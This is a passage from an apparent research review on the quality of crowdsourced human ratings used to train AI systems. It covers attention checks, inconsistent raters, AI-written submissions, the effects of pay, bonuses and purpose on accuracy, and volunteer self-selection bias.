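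Few researchers require Master workers. Of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk, only one did, and two-thirds set no requirement for workers' records. Filtering ordinary workers with all five checks would take about six times the budget if researchers also paid those who failed.

### Different platforms, different checks

Mechanical Turk did much better in earlier comparisons. In *Online panels in social science research*, Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick synonyms for four common words, such as "moody". On Mechanical Turk, 94.1% of 474 workers with good records got all four right, against 68.3% of 782 people from Prime Panels, a service that combines several market research panels. This study and the 2024 one used different checks, so comparing them does not measure how far the platform declined. A synonym test also measures knowledge of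 English, which is useful if raters will be reading English texts, but someone who fails it may have been trying hard.

In early 2021, Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*) gave 2,096 people on several platforms two bogus items and an instructional manipulation check. Requiring people to pass at least two of the three checks would have kept almost everyone from Mechanical Turk, Prolific (a platform for recruiting research participants) and the filtered version of Pollfish (a survey service that mostly reaches people on their phones). It would have excluded between a fifth and a quarter of the people from Qualtrics's panel and from Pollfish without its filter. Requiring all three passes made these differences larger. People passed the bogus items much more often than the manipulation check, which separated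 the platforms best.

In the study by Esch and colleagues, passing all three checks went with higher reliability in 14 of 18 comparisons. However, they measured reliability by Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people's answers to different items on the same scale agree. Shimoni and Axelrod explain how careless answers can inflate alpha. If half of a group clicks randomly between 1 and 2, and the other half between 6 and 7, alpha will be close to 1, even though no individual's answers will match when the questions are repeated.

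### Paid and unpaid participants

Shamon and Berning compared a German commercial panel, whose members received one euro for completing the survey, with a research panel whose members received nothing. The survey was about what people in various situations ought to earn. The table shows how many of those who started the survey failed each check in the versions where the researchers explained the check's purpose.

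| Check | Paid panel (204 people) | Unpaid panel (212 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus item: "I was born before 1920" | 7% | 0% |
| Instructed item: mark "applies completely" | 8% | 0.5% |
| Instruction to enter 0 for a facility manager's pay | 69% | 55% |
| Instruction above the last of ten similar tasks | 80% | 68% |

The first two checks classed almost everyone in the unpaid panel as attentive, while the last two classed most of them as careless. Those who failed the last two had evidently read the questions but skipped the instructions above them, especially once the tasks became repetitive. This difference between checks helps explain why published failure rates vary so much. Shamon and Berning cite figures from 3.5% to 78%, including 46% for the manipulation check that Oppenheimer and colleagues used in 2009.

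Skipping the instructions in a survey may do no harm if the question is clear by itself. It matters more when rating AI outputs, because the instructions usually contain the criteria. A rater who reads both answers closely but never learns that accuracy should count for more than style is engaged but unreliable. Developers may therefore want a manipulation check even though it would be too severe for most surveys.

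Payment is a likely reason for the difference between the panels, since it attracts people who have no other reason to take part. But Shamon and Berning did not assign payment at random, and the unpaid panel was much better educated. Unpaid participants also dropped out more often (20%, against 11% of paid participants). Some bored volunteers probably left, while bored people in the paid panel stayed to collect their euro. In this way, paying per completed task can keep careless people in the data.

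The researchers also estimated measurement quality, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation in answers reflects the opinion in question rather than chance or the format of the answer scale. In the paid panel, removing people who failed the bogus or instructed item raised the score from 0.577 to 0.631, almost the same as the 0.632 for the unpaid participants, who had seen no checks.

### How checks change behaviour

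Some researchers worry that checks annoy honest participants by signalling distrust. Shamon and Berning tested this by randomly deciding who saw the checks. People who saw them, with an explanation, gave slightly better answers in both panels. Measurement quality rose from 0.565 to 0.577 among paid participants and from 0.632 to 0.667 among unpaid ones, though they did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. In the unpaid panel, the share who left early fell from 25% to 16%, mostly because people with little interest in the topic were more likely to stay.

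So the checks seem to have encouraged people, at least when the researchers gave a reason for them. A threat may work less well. *Understanding Insufficient Effort Responding from a Self-Determination Theory Perspective* (Cheung, 2019) reports that neither a warning message nor a supervised laboratory was enough to stop careless answers among students.

An attention check that makes raters more careful can improve their answers, but this also makes it a poorer measure of their attention. A rater who recognises a check may read the next few items carefully and then relax. Shamon and Berning cite the view that carelessness is a passing state, so the same person may be attentive in a short, interesting study and careless in another. Passing one check near the start of a shift is therefore weak evidence that a rater is still attentive at the eightieth comparison. Gold items spread through the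 shift would give better evidence, as long as raters can't recognise them.

### Who gets removed

Filtering can also make a panel less representative. Shamon and Berning review four studies in which men, younger people and those with less education tended to fail checks more often. The difference was statistically significant for education in three studies, for age in two and for gender in one. A mild filter would change a panel's make-up only slightly, but one that removes four-fifths of the people, like the strictest one on Mechanical Turk, could change it a great deal.

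Shamon and Berning cite several studies in which people with little interest in the subject failed more attention checks. Cheung found that careless answering was associated with a lack of motivation for studying and taking part in research. A developer who uses attention checks to filter raters may therefore be unintentionally filtering partly by interest. That may help with questions of fact, but it is a drawback when the raters are supposed to represent the public.

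### Attentive raters who contradict themselves

All of these methods assume that an attentive rater has a judgment to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on some issues were only weakly related to their earlier answers, which suggested that many had no settled opinion. If raters are like this, they could read every word, pass every check and still give ratings that don't reflect any real opinion.

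Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of these 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses, so in the other 71 the rater may have noticed a real difference.

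The researchers then examined 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 47 and later 1 to a chatbot that only repeated the user's question. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 pairs to the rater having no opinion, 14 to an opinion made up on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

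This classification relied heavily on the content of the exchange. When someone's scores for a greeting varied, the researchers concluded that the person had no opinion about greetings. But a bored rater dragging the slider to random positions could also produce scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent, but they give no figures.

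The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. The researchers picked out seven pairs of similar requests and judged three to be equivalent in meaning. On those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording shaped the rater's opinion. However, the two requests used different technical terms, so the rater may have lacked the domain knowledge to understand one of them, a problem no attention check can detect.

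### Does removing inconsistent raters improve the labels?

Their most striking figure is that leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. It comes from a separate analysis that did not use the seven pairs. The researchers sorted the requests into categories of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater who had scored at least five requests in a category:

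inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores in the category / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a category as they do overall. Most raters had average ratios below 1, so their scores were not random. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases scores towards leniency as well as adding noise.

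But careful raters can also produce scattered scores. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from mildly worrying to extremely dangerous. One rater gives all of them 100. Another gives them 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100, in order of severity. If random sets of either person's scores have a variance of 900, the first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is above 0.5, even though only the second rater distinguished between the requests. The formula adjusts for people who use only a small part of the scale for everything, but not for people who give the maximum to everything in a serious category. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also harsher.

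The changed verdicts are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some requests are borderline, so drawing from a random half would probably have changed some verdicts as well, but the researchers report no such comparison. There is also no gold label to show which verdicts were right. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether that would help.

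They also found that age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. They estimate that differences between raters account for about 11% of the remaining variation, and differences between categories of harm for about half. If so, screening people in advance would help little. But again, anyone who reads carefully will give scattered scores in a category that covers a wide range of severity. The predictors also did not include interest in the subject or tested knowledge of it, so the result doesn't show whether interested raters are more consistent.

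Repeating items exactly avoids the problem of varying severity. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Suppose attentive raters make the same choice again 75% of the time, close to the 74% that Abercrombie and colleagues measured on difficult items, while random clickers do so 50% of the time. If developers keep only raters who make the same choice on at least 13 of 20 repeats, they will reject about 10% of the attentive raters and admit about 13% of the random clickers. They should also swap the positions of the two answers in the repeat, because otherwise a rater who always chooses the left-hand answer will get a perfect score.

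### Answers written by AI

Researchers used to catch careless participants by asking them to explain an answer in their own words, because nobody can write a sensible explanation by clicking at random. Language models have weakened this method. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and detection software could recognise AI-written text of the kind participants submit in online studies. People identified the source correctly 76% of the time, but the researchers judged the software completely unusable.

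An accuracy of 76% is too low for deciding whom to exclude. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations come from an AI system, and a reviewer is right 76% of the time about both kinds. The reviewer will catch 76 of the AI-written explanations but also accuse 216 honest people, so only about a quarter of the accusations will be correct. Lebrun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people recognised AI-written answers only 40% of the time. Today's models write better than those in either study, so recognising their answers has probably become harder.

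A participant can also let an AI agent complete the whole task. An agent that can read the page can pass instructed items and simple sums. A capable language model would also correctly answer items about whether marathon runners get tired or whether a cancer diagnosis makes people glad. Most of the ordinary workers in the 2024 test failed at least one of these items, so they were probably not relying on such a model. If more workers start to use one, the same checks will remove careless people and keep the automated accounts. Response times and repeated items offer little protection, since an agent can wait before answering and may well be more consistent than a person.

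Raters who paste in an AI system's verdicts may do well on hidden gold items, and on questions of fact the pasted verdicts could be more accurate than the raters' own judgment. But when many raters consult the same model, they will share its mistakes, and their close agreement will look like a sign of quality. The ratings will also mislead developers who wanted to know what people prefer, even where they contain no factual errors.

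Lebrun and colleagues think only the crowdsourcing platforms can deal with AI-written submissions systematically, but they do not see how the platforms would do it. They expect that if these submissions become common enough, detecting them will cost researchers more than they save by working online.

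## Can higher pay or a sense of purpose make paid raters more accurate?

Developers can give raters a reason to take care instead of trying to catch careless ones. They can raise the flat rate for a task, offer a bonus for accuracy, explain how the work will help people, or make the task more interesting. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that pay can affect who accepts the work, how much of it they do, and how well they do it. Purpose and interest can also affect all three.

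These effects are easy to confuse, because a set of labels can improve even if no worker becomes more accurate. Suppose half of the workers are 80% accurate and half are 60% accurate. If they all label the same number of items, 70% of the labels will be right. If higher pay leads the accurate workers to label three times as many items as the others, the figure rises to 75%. Higher pay improved the labels in Kazai's experiment largely in this way.

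The table shows what we would expect each change to do.

| Change | Who accepts | How much they do | How well they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher flat pay | More people, including some who only want the money | More, if they can choose | Little change, unless they fear that poor work will go unpaid |
| Bonus for accuracy | People who expect to earn it | Less, if they doubt they will earn it | Better, if effort improves the answer |
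| Helpful purpose | People who care about the cause | More | Better, if they would otherwise be careless |
| More interesting task | Little change, if people discover it only after starting | More | Better, if boredom was causing mistakes |

The interest in the last row comes from the design of the task, such as giving some workers a puzzle to solve. Researchers can assign that at random, which they can't do with a lasting interest in a subject like medicine. These experiments therefore show the effect of making a task more interesting, but not how well people who already care about the subject would rate.

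### Higher flat pay

In two early experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009, *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*) found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. They attributed this to anchoring, meaning that workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than workers who were paid less. However, a quota system, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each unit.

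Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents. The researchers then promised a random third of the workers an extra dollar whatever they did, and another third an extra dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers had already accepted the job, so the offers could not affect who took it. Both groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered nothing extra.

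Ho and colleagues think the unconditional dollar helped because workers were afraid of rejection. Employers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for poor work, which also damages the worker's approval rating, so a better-paid worker has more to lose. To test this, the researchers told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their 50 cents. With the guarantee, workers with no extra pay found 1.5 fewer mistakes, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer.

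Fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation, though. These differences imply that the unconditional dollar led workers to find about 1.5 more mistakes even when they had the guarantee and so had little to fear. Some of them may have doubted the guarantee, or wanted to repay a generous employer. In a later experiment, a surprise payment improved work no more than the same amount announced in advance. This suggests that the surprise itself didn't motivate workers, but they could still have been grateful for good pay they knew about from the start.

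Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier researchers had found no benefit from higher pay. Some had used tasks so easy that people did them well for very little pay. Others had used instructions or training to tell workers how good their work had to be, so workers didn't have to guess.

### Why pay changes some workers and not others

Ho and colleagues describe a worker's choice with this formula:

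U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here q is the quality of the work, p is the basic pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of that quality. The worker chooses the quality that maximizes U, the expected benefit.

Suppose a worker can do a task quickly or carefully. Care takes extra effort that the worker values at 20 cents, and the worker believes it raises the chance of acceptance from 70% to 95%. If the job pays 50 cents, care adds only 12.5 cents of expected pay, so the worker hurries. If it pays $1.50, care adds 37.5 cents and is worth the effort. A bonus can also make care worthwhile, for less money. If basic pay is 50 cents and care makes a $1 bonus 40 percentage points more likely, care adds 52.5 cents.

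Interest enters the formula through c(q), the cost of care, which is lower for someone who enjoys the work and can even be negative. If care costs an interested worker only 5 cents, that worker will be careful for 50 cents without any bonus. Someone who finds care so tedious that it costs 80 cents will hurry even with the bonus. The bonus changes the behavior only of workers in between. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes a matching result from an experiment by Yin and Chen, in which very engaged and very unengaged workers seemed insensitive to pay, while those in the middle did better work for more money.

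### Bonuses for accuracy

In the proofreading experiment, the bonus led workers to find as many additional mistakes as the unconditional dollar did, but it cost less because only about half of them earned it. Pay averaged 97 cents with the bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional dollar. The researchers spent about 36 cents extra per additional mistake found with the bonus, compared with 77 cents with higher flat pay.

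Ho and colleagues also tested a task in which workers judged whether two pictures were identical. They invited 800 workers from a pool they had recruited earlier and showed each worker only one offer, so nobody could choose the best-paid version. Workers offered $1.50 did better than those offered 50 cents, but workers offered 50 cents plus a $1 bonus for getting 80% right did better than both.

The size of the bonus mattered in another proofreading experiment, where 5 cents made little or no difference and each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. The benefit levelled off as the bonus grew, which could explain why Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. Their smallest bonus was four times the basic pay, and they had no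 group without a bonus, so even the smallest may have produced most of the possible benefit.

The conditions for earning the bonus also mattered. Workers who had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found did better than those with no bonus, though the result for 25% was only marginally significant. Requiring 100% produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes did worst, below even those with no bonus. Their target was practically the same as 25% of 20 mistakes, but they found 1.9 fewer than the 25% group. They hadn't stopped reading earlier than the 25% group, but workers in that group didn't know how many mistakes there were and may have kept looking in case they needed more than five.

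A bonus can reward extra work without rewarding accuracy. In *Qrowdsmith* (Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023), 800 people counted cars, bicycles and other objects in street photographs. Four of the eight versions of the task offered people a reward for doing 11 more photographs when they had finished their paid work and were about to leave. Of those offered another 50 pence, 35% accepted and finished, compared with 18% of those offered points and 17% of those offered a badge. Quality fell after people accepted a reward, and it fell most among those working for money, who also sped up. Raters who earn more by finishing sooner have an obvious reason to hurry, but the money may not have caused the whole decline, because the people who accepted may have differed from those who left and may have been getting tired.

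### When more effort doesn't help

Money can improve accuracy only on tasks where workers could do better by trying harder. Ho and colleagues call these tasks effort-responsive, and tested the idea by offering bonuses for two tasks that didn't seem effort-responsive.

In the first, 220 workers copied out handwritten text. Those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, and a $1 bonus made no significant difference. On the harder of two images, accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.5%, which could be due to chance. Most of the words were easy to read, so workers who tried harder had few errors to correct.

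In the other task, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, which left room for improvement, but none of the three bonus schemes made a significant difference. Workers seem to have been unable to make out some words however hard they listened.

The time workers spent on each task fits this explanation. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found among proofreaders without a bonus, and with 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. Time had no significant relationship with accuracy in the handwriting and audio tasks. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a small trial at flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who spend longer do better.

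Such a trial can mislead because able people may work faster, which would hide the benefit of effort, or because conscientious people may be both slower and more skilled, which would exaggerate it. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the benefit of taking longer appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, so a trial without that adjustment would have suggested that a bonus was pointless.

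Even very large payments may fail to correct mistaken reasoning. Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave students in Nairobi problems that commonly produce biased answers, such as estimates of probability that ignore how common something is. When students could earn more than a month's typical income, they took about 40% longer to answer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The money evidently made them try harder, but they didn't notice that their approach was wrong.

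A bonus could make the bored rater read both answers about a cold, but neither rater would learn from the bonus alone that antibiotics don't work against viruses. If they are allowed to look things up, they might learn it because the bonus makes a search worth their time. The limits of a rater's ability therefore depend partly on the rules of the task, though searching only helps with some questions. Raters can look up whether antibiotics cure colds, but not what a speaker with a strong accent said. Even when a search would help, the keen amateur may not do one, since people rarely check what they are sure they know.

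### Paying for accuracy without a right answer

Developers need to measure accuracy to pay for it. When they have no gold labels, they can pay raters for agreeing with one another. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentive schemes and found that work was most accurate when pay depended on predicting other workers' answers.

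Four of the schemes paid according to the quality of answers. Ho and colleagues report that only one of these, which penalised workers for disagreeing with others, did significantly better than the control condition. The bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30 cents, so the money probably didn't motivate workers much. Thinking about how someone else would answer may have made them consider the question more carefully.

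Paying raters for agreement is risky when many of them share a mistake. If most believe that antibiotics cure colds, a rater who knows better will earn more by agreeing with them. The payment would turn a common error into an almost unanimous one. It would also distort opinion surveys, since raters would report what they expect others to prefer.

Another option is to pay raters for passing attention checks. *Complex tasks and motivating crowdworkers* (Adena and Harke, 2021) describes a planned experiment in which about 4,500 people would read newspaper articles about natural disasters and answer questions. Most of the answers were hard to verify, so the bonus depended on three simple attention checks. Some participants would start with the full payment and lose 25 pence for each check they failed, while others would start with less and gain 25 pence for each check they passed.

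Adena and Harke expected people threatened with a loss to "work to rule", doing well on what the employer could verify and putting less effort into the rest. The published plan contains no results. Raters comparing chatbot answers have the same temptation too, because if they can recognise the gold items, a bonus for getting those right will make them careful only on those items.

The plan also included encouragement that didn't depend on the quality of the work. Some participants would see praise, such as "Great work!", and others would see thanks, such as "Your help makes a difference!" The researchers expected thanks to work better, because too much praise might make people overconfident and less attentive.

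### A helpful purpose

Telling workers that they are helping others is a cheaper way to motivate them than raising their pay. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) varied both the pay and the purpose of a task on Mechanical Turk. They expected a helpful purpose to improve quality where higher pay had not, and their results supported this.

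Rogstadius and colleagues call this motivation intrinsic, but by Ryan and Deci's definition it is extrinsic. The experiment therefore shows that a worthwhile goal can improve work, but not that enjoying the work does.

Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner found a different pattern in an experiment with about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers, who labelled medical images. Some were told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, and others got no explanation. Those who knew the purpose were more likely to take part and labelled more images, but the quality of their labels did not differ significantly. The researchers told a third group that its labels would be thrown away. These workers labelled as many images as the group with no explanation, but less accurately.

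Both experiments show that purpose can matter, but their results differ on whether a helpful purpose makes work more accurate. The results from Chandler and Kapelner's third group suggest that developers should at least avoid making the work seem pointless. Raters often see only a long series of answers to compare, and may reasonably wonder whether anyone uses their choices. Explaining how their choices are used takes little effort, but it could also influence the ratings. Someone told that the work will make chatbots safer may start to mark down every answer that sounds risky, including harmless ones.

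### Curiosity

Law, Yin and colleagues tried to make a dull task interesting in *Curiosity Killed the Cat, but Makes Crowdwork Better* (2016). Workers on Mechanical Turk transcribed recorded sentences from an essay about the tennis player Roger Federer. The researchers chose this essay because it aroused the least interest of five texts they had shown to 98 other workers. Workers received 45 cents for the first three sentences. They could then stop at any time or continue for 1 cent per sentence, up to a total of 30 sentences. The researchers assumed that workers who continued for such low pay had reasons other than money.

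The researchers randomly divided 500 workers into five groups and excluded four obvious spammers. One group only did the transcription. The other four also had to guess who the article was about, and three of these received gradual clues. One saw the article with every sentence blacked out except those the worker had transcribed, another saw a photograph uncovered piece by piece, and the third saw the same photograph with its pieces scrambled.

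| Version | Finished all 30 sentences | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | 31% | 4.3% |
| Question without clues | 29% | 3.9% |
| Article revealed gradually | 47% | 3.6% |
| Photograph revealed in order | 36% | 4.0% |
| Photograph revealed in scrambled pieces | 47% | 3.5% |

More people worked to the end with either the gradually revealed article or the scrambled photograph than with plain transcription. Neither difference was significant in a simple comparison corrected for multiple tests, but both were significant after the researchers adjusted for workers' enjoyment, effort and sense of competence. Error rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but they were already low, which left little room for curiosity to reduce them.

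Law and colleagues based their design on the theory that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, provided the gap seems small enough to close. A question without clues gave workers no way to close the gap, while the ordinary photograph let them close it too soon. Workers who guessed correctly from the ordinary photograph typically did so after five sentences, compared with more than 20 for the article and the scrambled photograph.

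Curiosity seems to have kept some people from quitting at difficult passages. The tenth sentence was one of the longest, and 11% of the workers who only transcribed left just before it. In the two most successful versions, only 2% to 3% left at that point. A similar effect could be useful in rating, where a long pair of answers may tempt people to leave. But the experiment doesn't show whether curiosity would also prevent careless clicking by raters who have to finish a batch to be paid.

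The puzzle helped less when the text was already interesting, so this kind of design is most useful for dull topics. The researchers repeated the experiment with an article on imposter syndrome, the feeling of not deserving one's success. About 65% of workers finished it without a puzzle, and about 60% finished when the text was revealed gradually.

In the Federer experiment, workers who guessed the player's name correctly before the text revealed it were more likely to finish (62%, against 24% of those who guessed wrong) and made fewer errors. Law and colleagues suggest that these workers already knew something about Federer and were more curious as a result. But the researchers didn't measure what workers knew beforehand, and people who worked longer and transcribed more accurately also had a better chance of working out the name.

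### Variety, games and feedback

Other changes to a task have made people feel or behave differently without making them more accurate. In *Paintings, Not Noise* (2024), Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche had 176 Mechanical Turk workers decide whether each of 44 car advertisements showed joy, social status, human relationships, or freedom and mobility. One group answered all four questions about one image before moving on to the next. A second group checked every image for one quality, then went through them again for the next quality. The third got images and questions in random order.

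Labels were about 85% accurate in all three groups. Workers who checked for one quality at a time found the task more varied than those with the random order, perhaps because random changes all felt alike. Workers in both ordered groups produced 11% to 15% more correct labels per minute than those with the random order. Across the groups, people who found the task more varied also reported more intrinsic motivation and less boredom, but they did not perform significantly better.

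These workers had good records, received $9.15 for about an hour's work and got training before they started. The pay and selection may have been enough to make them careful. The same seems to have been true in Kazai's accepted tasks, where bored workers did about as well as interested ones.

Turning the task into a game had little effect in the street photograph experiment. Maddalena and colleagues gave some users profiles, badges and a scoreboard. As a group, these users labelled about 10% more additional photographs than users without these features, but the typical user labelled slightly fewer. A few people who became absorbed in the game accounted for the increase.

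Feedback could motivate workers or help them learn. Hijikata and Ishizaki (2025), in *Influence of deliverable evaluation feedback and additional reward on worker's motivation*, asked 845 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform to tell two very similar flowers apart. Everyone could do one or two rounds of 20 pictures, for 50 yen a round. Some learned their score after the first round. Others learned their score and also received a 25-yen bonus if they had got at least 80% right.

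Scores rose between the rounds in all groups, even without feedback, so practice probably helped. People who were told their score did not improve more. They learned only what percentage they had got right, not which pictures they had got wrong, so they had little to learn from. Among workers who scored at least 80% in the first round, 85% of those who got feedback continued, against 80% of those who didn't. Hijikata and Ishizaki take this as evidence that feedback motivates good workers. But their test compared the feedback group with the other two groups combined, and far fewer people continued in one of those, the bonus group. The difference between 80% and 85% could easily be due to chance.

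The bonus lowered the proportion of workers who continued from 82% to 67%. Among workers who had scored below 80%, those in the bonus group averaged 85% in the second round, against 80% for those who received only feedback. However, only 61% of these weaker workers in the bonus group did the second round, compared with 80% in the feedback group, and individual workers did not improve significantly more with the bonus. The bonus may have raised the average mainly by prompting the workers who struggled most with the flowers to leave, though a developer would still get better labels, but fewer.

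### Does pay weaken interest?

If pay reduced raters' interest, a bonus could do harm in the long run. Psychologists call this crowding out. People who did something because they enjoyed it start to see it as a job and enjoy it less. According to Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory, this happens when people feel that a reward is controlling them. In the formula above, a payment that crowds out interest would raise c(q), the cost of taking care.

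Small payments seem most likely to do harm, since they may reduce enjoyment without offering much in return. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Compared with no bonus, a large enough bonus for correct answers improved their performance, but a very small one worsened it.

The bonus in the flower experiment may have crowded out workers' own motivation. Weak workers in the bonus group may have left because they didn't expect to earn the money. But good workers, who had just earned it, also left more often. In the bonus group 71% of them continued, compared with 85% of those who got only feedback. Hijikata and Ishizaki suggest that the bonus may have satisfied these workers, so they felt no need to go on. They may also have come to see the task as something they did for the money, and decided that it wasn't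 worth it.

A clear test of crowding out, in which pay weakens people's own motivation, would be to pay people for a while, stop, and see whether they then did worse than people who had never been paid. Yin and colleagues did something similar by changing the bonus between two tasks of the same type. Quality and effort rose when the second bonus was larger than the first, and fell when it was smaller. Crowding out could explain the fall, but workers may also have compared the second bonus with the first and felt underpaid. Either way, a developer may find it hard to withdraw a generous bonus.

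Rogstadius and colleagues found the opposite of crowding out, with higher pay and a helpful purpose together having a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose care costs a worker 20 cents and adds 25 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. If the pay is 50 cents, the expected gain from care is 12.5 cents. Raising the pay to 70 cents increases the gain to 17.5 cents, which is still less than the cost. A helpful purpose that reduces the cost to 15 cents is also not enough if the pay stays at 50 cents. With both changes, the gain of 17.5 cents exceeds the cost of 15 cents, so the worker takes care.

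The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford, which combined four decades of studies from schools, workplaces and physical activity. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives, which counts against the idea that payment generally destroys the benefits of interest. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity.

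Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when rewards depended directly on performance. This could happen even if nobody's enjoyment changed, although it looks like crowding out, in which rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. Suppose two workers each receive 50 cents, and the effort of being careful is as unwelcome as losing 5 cents to the more interested worker and 20 cents to the other. If only the first is careful without a bonus, interest predicts accuracy. If a $1 bonus makes both careful, interest no longer predicts accuracy, even though neither worker has become less interested. This would help a developer who has to work with bored raters, because a bonus could make them careful too.

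The meta-analysis doesn't show that interest causes better work, since people may enjoy what they are good at. Many of the activities it covers also reward months of practice, unlike a single rating.

### Motives that workers bring with them

*Payment schemes in online labour markets* (2023) comes closer to testing how bonuses affect people with different motives. In the experiment, 465 American workers added pairs of two-digit numbers in two rounds of two and a half minutes each. About 40% said they had come for fun, to contribute or to develop their skills, and the researchers classed them as intrinsically motivated. The rest were there because it was their full-time or part-time job. Everyone was paid a fixed $1 in the first round. In the second, most workers could also earn a bonus of 1 to 15 cents per correct answer.

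Accuracy rose by about 2% among workers who were offered a bonus, and by about 3% among those offered the largest bonus. Accuracy was already 91.5% in the first round, so there was little room to improve. Over the whole experiment, workers with intrinsic motives were 1.2% less accurate than the others and got 5.8% fewer sums right.

The results don't show clearly whether the bonus crowded out intrinsic motivation. The intrinsically motivated workers improved by about 3% once the bonus was available, which suggests that it didn't discourage them. But the researchers report that these workers did worse than the others only in the second round, when the bonuses applied. Motives weren't randomly assigned, and the workers who came for fun may also have differed from full-time workers in experience.

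Few people have a lasting interest in adding two-digit numbers, so even this experiment tested a general liking for online tasks more than interest in a subject. The curiosity that Law and colleagues created also differed from lasting interest. One of their workers stopped transcribing once the mystery person's identity seemed clear. A tennis enthusiast might have kept going to read the rest of the article, or stopped because it contained nothing new.

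## Who turns up when enthusiasts volunteer, and how good is their work?

In most of the experiments on pay and purpose, researchers assigned people to versions of a task. In ordinary rating projects, people choose their own tasks, and a subject tends to attract those who already care about it. This self-selection changes the sample before rating begins, so ratings can be misleading even when every rater is careful.

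### How interest skews an average

Survey researchers explain self-selection with leverage-saliency theory, which Groves, Singer and Corning (2000) described in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*. Leverage is how much a feature of the invitation, such as its topic, length or payment, matters to a particular person. Saliency is how prominent the invitation makes that feature. Someone who wants to help the community may agree to take part without payment, so money matters less to that person than to others.

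Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, drew three predictions from the theory. People should agree more often to a survey on a topic that interests them, money should narrow the gap between the interested and the uninterested, and the gap should distort some of the survey's results. They tested these predictions by offering surveys on five topics, with two levels of incentive, to people from five populations with known links to the topics. Gummer and colleagues report that the first prediction held.

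An invented example shows how the distortion arises. A developer invites 1,000 people to score a chatbot's long, technical answers about computers. The 200 who are computer enthusiasts would give the answers 8 out of 10, and the other 800 would give them 5. Without payment, 50% of the enthusiasts and 5% of the others take part. Payment raises these shares to 60% and 30%.

| Who gives a score | Enthusiasts | Others | Average score |
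|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 200 | 800 | 5.6 |
| Unpaid volunteers | 100 | 40 | 7.1 |
| People who accept the payment | 120 | 240 | 6.0 |

In general:

volunteers' average − everyone's average = cov(p, y) / mean of p

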